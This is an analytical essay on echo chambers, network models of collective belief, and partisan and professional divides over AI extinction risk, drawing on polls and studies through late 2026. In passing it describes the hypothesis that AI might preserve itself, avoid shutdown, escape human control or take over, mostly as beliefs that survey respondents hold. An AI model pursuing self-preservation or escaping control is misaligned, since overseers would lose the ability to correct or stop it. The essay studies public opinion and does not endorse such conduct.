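Nguyen offers another reason why changing what people read might not change their minds. Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant sources, often by accident. For example, someone who gets the news from friends will miss whatever those friends don't share. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders. To join, people must accept a set of core beliefs that includes reasons for this distrust.

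Suppose an engineer publishes sound evidence that a reactor is safe. People in a bubble haven't seen it, but they will consider it fairly if somebody shows it to them. People in an echo chamber may have read all of it, but they have learned that all engineers lie for the industry. They would expect an engineer to publish such evidence whether or not the reactor was safe, so it doesn't change their beliefs. Nguyen complains that researchers often claim to have disproved echo chambers by showing that people see news from both sides, which is evidence only against bubbles.

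The leader of an echo chamber can also use outsiders' criticism to gain followers' trust. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who warns followers that outsiders will call them lunatics. When outsiders do, the followers dismiss the criticism because they expected it, and the leader appears to have made a correct prediction. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. But the correct prediction is hardly a reason to trust the leader more, because outsiders would call the group lunatics whether the leader was right or wrong.

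Members of a bubble need information, but members of an echo chamber will dismiss information until they trust somebody outside it. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father had groomed him to lead the movement. At college, a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black eventually gave up the movement and spent years rebuilding his beliefs. This is a single case, which Nguyen chose because it ended well, and Nguyen admits that it is an open question how to build such trust reliably.

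Nguyen also warns that exposing members of an echo chamber to outside views is likely to strengthen their beliefs. The evidence for this is thinner and comes mainly from a study of the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh. His listeners kept their beliefs despite frequent contact with opposing views, but this doesn't show that the contact strengthened those beliefs. Experiments have rarely found that contrary arguments backfire. However, Velez and Liu did find some signs of backfire when the arguments were insulting, and members of an echo chamber have learned to expect insults from outsiders.

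It is harder to say which groups are echo chambers. Carey and Ventham (2025) argue in *There is no fresh air* that the usual definitions, including Nguyen's, fit almost every group people belong to, and that nobody could manage without such groups. Nguyen comes close to conceding this. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people, and Nguyen admits to ignoring the moral views of anyone who favors therapy to change people's sexual orientation.

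Nguyen objects to distrusting people solely because they are outsiders, whatever their record. This distinction is useful but difficult to apply from inside a group. A person raised in an echo chamber may investigate outside experts energetically and reject them for reasons that seem good, because all the standards for judging experts came from the group.

Nguyen thinks people probably set up or maintain most echo chambers on purpose, to hold power. But similar distrust could develop without that intention. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated people who wanted only to be accurate but knew little about how reliable their sources were. Their social networks and a common strategy for judging sources both made their beliefs diverge, and each made the other's effect worse. The problem was worse in larger networks.

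### What separation is good for

Enclaves also protect ideas that would not survive elsewhere. In *Going to Extremes*, Sunstein notes that cultural minorities can have disproportionately little influence in mixed groups, and thinks it makes sense then to give them somewhere to develop their views. The same argument applies to an unpopular theory about a technology. In mixed groups, its supporters might spend all their time defending the first premise and never find out whether the rest of the theory works. Sunstein adds that nobody can say in general whether enclaves will move in a good direction.

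In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found a more surprising benefit. He imagines four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. As in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, only the two who favor the new treatment test it. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both tests count slightly against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2/3.

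If all four share their results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again and they never discover the mistake. In this example, bad luck of this kind happens 16% of the time. But if the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would still have been 56%, so she would have carried on testing and might have found out that the treatment works.

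Zollman then simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on the wrong treatment more often than groups arranged in a ring, in which each researcher saw only two neighbors' results. But the well-connected groups were much faster. Among all the ways of connecting six researchers, the chance of success varied only between 80% and 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds of experiments to over a thousand. A community facing an urgent danger might reasonably accept a higher risk of error to reach an answer sooner.

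Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the benefit of sparse communication depends on the model's parameter values, and that communication patterns matter less when the question is easier to answer. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue more generally that many ways of improving teamwork succeed because they keep a group exploring different solutions for a while instead of settling on one too soon.

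These models support having several groups that work separately, which is different from having one group that hears only itself. Zollman's researchers don't choose neighbors who agree with them, and they accept any result they hear. If everyone in a field belonged to the same enclave, they could give up on an alternative together, as the four researchers did.

### When insulation harms judgment

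Separation does more harm the longer it lasts. In *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes an experiment in which people tried to solve a problem over several rounds. Those who constantly saw each other's answers explored too few possibilities. Those who saw them only every third round did best, because they had time to try their own ideas but could still copy a good one.

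How sure people are when they separate also matters. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a community can keep more than one option under consideration either by limiting communication or by having members with extreme beliefs. If it has both, the disagreement never ends and the community fails to settle on the better option. Enclaves are likely to have both, because discussion among like-minded people can produce extreme beliefs.

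Contact with opponents seems to help most when people have to produce something together. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analyzed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically mixed teams of editors wrote better articles than teams of moderates or teams from one side. The editors chose which articles to work on, so mixed teams may have had other advantages. But liberals and conservatives who edit the same page have to deal with each other's objections, while people who see opposing posts on Facebook can ignore them.

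Finally, not hearing outside critics, or learning to distrust them, does the most harm where experience can't correct mistakes. Zollman's isolated researchers do well because patients keep getting better or worse, whatever anyone believes. Existential risks give almost no such feedback, so a group that studies them depends on outside critics for correction.

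## Does the public's view of AI danger follow worldview or party?

Most people hear about AI from news reports, politicians and friends, as earlier generations heard about nuclear power, and don't belong to a group that studies existential risks. If Douglas and Wildavsky's theory holds for AI, egalitarians should be among AI's strongest critics, and Democrats should worry about it more than Republicans do. Surveys in 2021 found that Republicans were more worried. Democrats have since become the more worried party, but most supporters of both parties see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

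### Worldviews and AI in 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's scales. They also measured general risk aversion and techno-skepticism, which is discomfort with new technology and suspicion of the people who develop it. Participants rated how much AI would benefit them and society, and said whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

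Together, the four values predicted opinions much better than worldviews had in the studies Sjöberg reviewed. The full model explained 26% of the variance in whether people expected AI to benefit society, compared with 11% without the values. For government regulation, the figures were 20% and 8%. But much of this improvement may come from techno-skepticism. People scored higher on it if they agreed that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which already expresses most of an opinion about AI. Dake's egalitarianism scale had a similar flaw.

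Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as the theory predicts. But egalitarians were also more supportive, even of AI-controlled weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies, although AI developers increasingly recognized that such systems can discriminate. Or perhaps most people in 2021 did not yet associate AI with big industry or with either political party.

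The researchers also surveyed 425 students, most of them working in technology, at the end of a graduate AI course. The students' support for using AI was over a point higher than the public's on a five-point scale, but their support for government regulation was almost the same. Cultural values generally affected the students' opinions in the same direction as they affected the public's.

None of these questions concerned catastrophe. Participants judged uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and predicting where crimes will occur. Opinions about these uses are a poor guide to beliefs about extinction. Someone might welcome software that detects cancer and still fear that a far more capable system will escape human control, while someone else might oppose predictive policing as unfair to minorities and think talk of extinction absurd. Whether to use a technology also depends on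 what people value, unlike the probability that it will kill everyone.

### The parties change places

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the longest series of answers by party. Each year, Pew asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the shares who were more concerned, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

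| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, 7 points |

Since 2023, concern about AI has changed mostly among liberal Democrats, where it rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, where it fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Some of this change may come from people who switched their political label rather than their view of AI.

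A stable worldview can't explain this reversal by itself. If egalitarians disliked AI because of their idea of a good society, they should have disliked it in 2021 too. Something about AI or its political associations must have changed. President Trump returned to office in 2025, canceled his predecessor's order on AI safety and formed close ties with AI companies. A Democrat might have turned against AI because Trump favored it. But a Democrat who thinks AI is safe only under strict regulation also had reason to become more worried, whatever they thought of Trump.

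Conservatives became more relaxed about AI in daily life, but not about the possibility that it will end humanity. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The new gap came almost entirely from liberals becoming more worried.

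Other surveys have found no political division in overall concern about AI. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (July 2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Clearer Thinking, a research group, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. The Wisconsin figures combine people who think AI is somewhat risky with people who think it is very risky, so they can easily hide differences between the parties in how worried people are.

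### Extinction divides voters less than economics does

A Politico poll surveyed 2,064 American adults on September 13–15, 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% didn't know, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*.

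*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. In both groups, 17% chose the most extreme answer, but 26% of Harris voters and only 17% of Trump voters chose the next most extreme, a significant risk.

How worried Americans seem about AI depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These answers are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might be very concerned about it and still not call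 it a high risk. The polls therefore show how many people are worried, but not how likely they think an existential catastrophe is.

The difference between the parties also depends on the question. The next table compares answers from Politico's poll, the ABC poll and a September poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Politico grouped respondents by their 2024 vote, while the other two polls grouped them by party.

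| Answer | Dates in 2026 | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 13–15 | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| AI development should pause | September 13–15 | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 18–21 | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| High risk of human extinction | October 9–13 | 24% | 40% | 16 |
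| High risk of more economic inequality | October 9–13 | 36% | 66% | 30 |

The gap was widest on inequality, a subject the parties argued about long before AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that helps to explain this. In *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They grouped people by their patterns of answers and found four sets of beliefs, ranging from strong support to feeling threatened.

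These beliefs aligned with people's existing political preferences and predicted which policies they wanted. People who saw AI as a threat preferred measures to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. Parties already have positions on unions, regulation and free markets that voters can apply to AI, but they have no comparable tradition on whether a machine could escape human control. Extinction would harm everyone, whereas protecting workers from automation may cost their employers money.

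Even on jobs, the more pessimistic party has changed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, the figures were 68% and 75%. Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit divisions over AI. Their survey shows that the divisions exist, but it doesn't show what would happen if politicians tried to exploit them.

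In Britain, too, politics is related to opinions about particular uses of AI. NatCen (2025), a social research organization, found that people's positions on the left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales both shaped their attitudes to AI technologies and their regulation. People with right-wing views were more positive about the benefits of a range of applications. This resembles the American finding on individualism, and both concern what AI should be used for rather than whether it might cause a catastrophe.

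### How a risk becomes a badge

Kahan argues that most risks never divide the public along cultural lines. A risk does so only once people treat opinions about it as signs of which group someone belongs to. Until then, identity-protective cognition doesn't shape people's views of the risk.

Kahan's account of two vaccines suggests that how people first hear of a risk can matter more than the risk itself. Many American states began requiring schoolchildren to have the hepatitis B vaccine with little controversy, although that virus can spread through sex. The vaccine against HPV, another sexually transmitted virus, divided the public after its manufacturer lobbied for laws requiring it for schoolgirls. Kahan argues that the reactions differed because parents learned about the hepatitis B vaccine from their doctors and about the HPV vaccine from political arguments on the news.

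A difference between parties therefore isn't enough to show that a belief has become a badge. Like Nora and Sam, Democrats and Republicans may trust different sources without anybody losing friends over what they believe. For AI to have become a badge, a Republican who feared it or a Democrat who didn't would have to suffer socially for that view, and none of these polls measured whether they do.

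It is also unclear whether political argument would be enough to divide people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in late 2024 on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and chose whether to support one of three petitions on Change.org.

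Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the optimistic and balanced statements each made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who had started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic statement on those who had started out negative, so participants did not move further apart. Battiston and colleagues conclude that discussing AI politically reduced polarization.

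This is good evidence that people will listen to arguments against their own view of AI, at least while the subject is fairly new to them. Only 24% of the comparison group knew that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction. It is much weaker evidence about whether people use opinions on AI to show loyalty to a group. Battiston and colleagues presented the statements as fictitious so that participants would not mistake them for a real politician's speech. Participants could not tell which party a statement came from, and agreeing with it revealed nothing about their loyalties. Kahan's theory predicts division when people know which side their group is on, which participants were not told. The experiment was also about jobs rather than catastrophe.

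In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, as some critics fear. In three experiments with 10,800 people, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more in any case. So people don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. The experiments did not test whether warnings of extinction take legislators' limited time away from immediate harms.

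### Has President Trump made AI danger a partisan question?

When asked on September 10, 2026, whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, Trump, the leader of the Republican Party, answered, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, Bloomberg). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to slow AI development, and the heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed with his concerns.

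On September 13, Trump blamed "negative forces", and the next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), an NPR report. In a phone call to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he said "the whole thing is a hoax", as Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reported. He also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he rejects too, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026). That comparison could matter more than the insults because it gives Republicans a familiar position to extend to AI.

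If Republicans take their view of AI danger from their party's leader, their fear of extinction should have fallen after these remarks. The available polls show no sudden collapse. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. But the total could also have stayed stable because Republicans became less worried while Democrats became more worried, and 14 months is a long time between polls.

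Two other polls give a weak hint of a shift. In Politico's poll, taken while Trump was making his remarks, about 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters saw a significant risk or near certainty that AI would destroy humanity. In the ABC poll a month later, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. "High" is stronger than "significant", so both figures should have fallen, but the Republican figure fell by 10 points and the Democratic one by only 3. Politico also used a different kind of sample, grouped by vote rather than party, and either this or the wording might explain the uneven drop.

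Many Republicans were not yet following Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. When asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation in AI, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety. Safety is easy to favor when the question mentions no downside, so this is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than it looks.

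Republican approval of Trump's handling of AI was about the same in September and October among those who gave an opinion. In the October ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved, as did 49% of other Republicans. The first group makes up about six in ten Republicans, so approval in the whole party was about 68%. In the September survey, approval was 69% if we leave out Republicans who were unsure. Including them lowers the September figure and makes approval seem to have risen by October, when almost everyone polled gave an opinion.

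Even a perfect pair of polls would have been hard to interpret, because Trump dismissed the warnings within days. Republicans heard both, and the warnings may have raised their fear while the dismissal lowered it. A fall in their fear would not have to come from motivated reasoning, since a Republican who believes that the president receives good advice about national security could treat his confidence as evidence. The party difference over AI in general had also appeared before September. In an NBC News poll in March, 56% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans viewed AI negatively, according to Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026).

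Political leaders have not divided neatly over AI, which may slow the process of views on it becoming a sign of political identity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading progressive, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing former adviser to Trump, headlined the same event in September, where speakers called for a stronger response to AI. Later that month, Trump announced that six leading AI developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including working with independent auditors. Many of the warnings also come from executives who are building the technology, so people who distrust big business can't simply take the opposite side from industry, as they could with nuclear power.

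## Are the communities that argue about AI closed to one another, and do their interests shape their views?

Most voters are only beginning to take sides on AI, but some people have argued about it professionally for more than a decade. They belong to camps with their own conferences, funders and online forums. Members of each camp often suspect the others of listening only to people who agree with them, or of believing whatever helps their careers and investments. Researchers have measured how separate two of the camps are but have published very little about the rest. There is also little data on whether people's interests shape their views, although many people make that accusation.

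### The camps in late 2026

Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a number of factions, most of which fit into four broad camps.

| Camp | Typical view | Prominent members |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety community | Advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, so governments should restrain its development | Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo |
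| AI ethics community | Bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers are happening now and matter more than hypothetical catastrophes | Timnit Gebru |
| Accelerationists and much of industry | AI will bring enormous benefits, and regulation would delay them or let China take the lead | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Jensen Huang |
| AI as a normal technology | AI is powerful, but predictions of utopia and of doom are both wrong | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

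Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, overlaps with the AI safety community and pays for much of its research. Some on the populist right, including Steve Bannon, worry about jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies.

Some people are hard to assign to one side. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped found a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he and Sam Altman published a memo on November 30, 2026, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Many safety researchers also work for the companies whose products they fear.

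### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

The best measurements come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 about safety or ethics. Papers that matched only terms on their safety list counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and built a network linking coauthors.

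Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The figure would have been about 50% if these authors had chosen partners without regard to side.

The divide between safety and ethics researchers may be less complete than it looks, because 51% of these authors had used terms from both lists. The figures for the whole network (83.1%), for safety researchers (73.5%) and for ethics researchers (68.2%) are exactly consistent if every author is counted on one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. But a single term from the other list was enough to make an author mixed, so many of the 51% may have had little to do with the other field.

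Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58% of these chains. The figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so it has little to do with the divide between the fields and instead reflects a few prolific authors who connect the whole network. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

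Specialization could explain much of this. Heart surgeons write mostly with other heart surgeons, but that isn't evidence that they are closed to the views of kidney specialists. Roytburg and Miller didn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighboring fields, so their results don't show whether the two are unusually far apart. They also acknowledge that people can read and learn from each other without writing papers together. Their results fit what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, but an echo chamber also requires distrust, which co-authorship data can't reveal.

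There is some distrust between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe how some critics attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety, while others dismiss AI ethics as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. They add that people on both sides may avoid the argument, or attend the same events and talk past each other. These descriptions don't show how common such hostility is.

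Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and existing harms, and safety researchers wrote more about risks from future capabilities, but both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The two sides therefore have plenty to discuss, though they also have real disagreements. Roytburg and Miller describe one complaint that work on remote dangers takes resources from people AI is harming now, and another that calls for justice are hard to turn into engineering.

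### How the safety community forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's center for technology policy (CITP) studied the AI safety community more closely in *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce each other. A student might read about superintelligence in a campus club, join an online forum, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and spend her evenings reading papers on the forum about making the company's models safe. She would then depend on one network for her information, her career and many of her friends.

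*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, highlights the study's findings that safety researchers form close-knit networks, share jargon and rely heavily on trust and reputation. The danger is a monoculture in which everybody makes the same mistakes. But physicists also use jargon and trust colleagues with good reputations. The study describes how beliefs spread, and these habits could spread true beliefs as well as false ones.

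Money also connects the community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. In the San Francisco Bay Area, safety researchers often have close friends and partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the field's work appears, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Safety researchers outside universities often ignored ordinary academic venues, the computer scientist David Krueger wrote, and one of their reasons was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

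A February 2026 survey gives some idea of what the community's leaders believe. Before a private summit on existential risk, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question covered all causes, not only AI, and disempowerment does not necessarily mean extinction. One respondent put the probability of extinction itself below 10%.

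The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the community does not impose a single number on its members. The lack of answers below 5% is unsurprising at a meeting for people who work on existential risk. People join such groups because they are worried, so the median answer is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

The leaders were also willing to move away from the field's traditional worry, which is AI taking over by itself. When asked where extra effort should go, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly toward less work on AI takeover. However, a critic pointed out that influential members had recommended more work on human power seizures in memos circulated before the summit. The critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos defending those ideas, polled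 them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organizer replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

This exchange took place in public, directly below the survey results. Krueger posted his criticism on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, and told its members that some academics considered them confidently ignorant. An echo chamber would be unlikely to publish such criticism or to fund a publication that does. Still, much of this criticism comes from people who accept that the danger is serious. The survey's critic wanted the summit to include other schools of thought about existential risk, which is different from including people who think the risk is negligible.

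There seems to be no comparable ethnography or network study of accelerationists or of people who see AI as a normal technology. The safety community may look unusually closed partly because researchers have studied it and because it does much of its arguing on public websites, while investors and executives do more of theirs in private. Researchers could still map which venture capitalists fund the same companies and political campaigns, as Transformer did with safety organizations and their donors. Until someone does, we can't say which camp is the most closed.

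### Experts who have read different things

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other saw AI as an agent that might try to preserve itself and escape control. Even so, 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

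Many of these experts knew little about the arguments for such risks. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would still pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variance). Safety researchers were slightly less familiar than others with some standard tools of machine learning.

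Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But skepticism may also cause unfamiliarity, because people who think the danger is absurd have little reason to learn the research vocabulary, while those who take it seriously learn it as they read. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but teaching the term to everyone else would not make them believe in it.

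Field also tested whether reading could change experts' minds. Participants read one of four texts chosen at random, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts had a clear effect on their opinions. This is mild evidence against the idea that skeptics are skeptical only because they haven't heard the arguments, but the test was weak. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and reading a short passage teaches people far less than studying the subject would.

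### What each camp stands to gain

The most familiar accusation against AI companies that warn about their own products is regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect the businesses they are supposed to restrain. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused people who publicized an AI-powered cyberattack of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic had issued the warning about the attack, and LeCun thought it was a way to manipulate legislators into restricting open-source models. Meta had released such models, so LeCun's employer also had something to lose. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that other critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it dangerously powerful.

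Accelerationists have an equally obvious interest in the opposite conclusion. Venture capitalists such as Andreessen own shares in technology companies, and Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that most AI companies use. Rules that slowed AI development could cost them a lot of money.

A safety researcher who decided that the danger was trivial might lose status and need another career. AI ethics researchers compete with safety researchers for funding and public attention, so they have a reason to regard talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, though the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that it did not distract the public from them. People who have built a reputation by calling AI a normal technology would be embarrassed to say that it might kill everyone.

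Most of these motives are guesses based on people's jobs, and some people have strong motives to believe the opposite. Many safety researchers love technology and hope that AI will cure diseases, so they would be delighted to discover that AI was safe. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the flaws of large language models, which suggests that her criticism went against her career interests.

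An employer can also influence a debate without changing its employees' views. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced a much lower bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. If so, outsiders would get a rosier picture of AI than the researchers had.

### Do people's jobs change what they believe?

Field reports average answers by type of job, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

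| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first statement, each group's answer suited its interests. But academics, who mostly had no AI product to sell, answered much more like industry employees than like safety researchers. Industry employees were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, although one might expect them to resent it most.

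These averages come from very few people. Every figure in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. Most of the safety researchers Field surveyed came from one fellowship program, which Field also took part in. About 10% of the people who received the survey by email responded.

Even a large, representative survey would not show that jobs shape beliefs, because someone who fears AI is more likely to apply for a job in AI safety, and someone who finds the fear silly is more likely to accept one building AI. To distinguish this selection from the job's influence on people's opinions, researchers would have to question people before they were hired and again a year or two later.

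Some evidence from AI companies fits poorly with a simple theory of self-interest. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many such employees own shares that could lose value if development slowed. But OpenAI said it had helped shape the petition's language, so its employees were hardly defying the company by signing. Some signatories may also have expected regulation to help their employers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, written when the petition had fewer signatures, says such letters always draw accusations of self-interest, but it does not treat that motive as proven.

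### When does a motive count against a belief?

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by attributing it to something unrelated to its truth, such as money. It works only to the extent that the person would have held or expressed the belief whatever the evidence showed.

Suppose Priya thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The chief executive of the company that built it then says it is dangerous. Priya thinks an executive with nothing to gain would give this warning 60% of the time if the system was dangerous and 10% of the time if it was not. But she suspects some executives would give it whether or not the system was dangerous, because they want rules that hurt their competitors.

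| Executives who would warn whatever the evidence | Chance of a warning if dangerous | Chance of a warning if not | Likelihood ratio | Priya's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Half | 80% | 55% | 1.45 | 27% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

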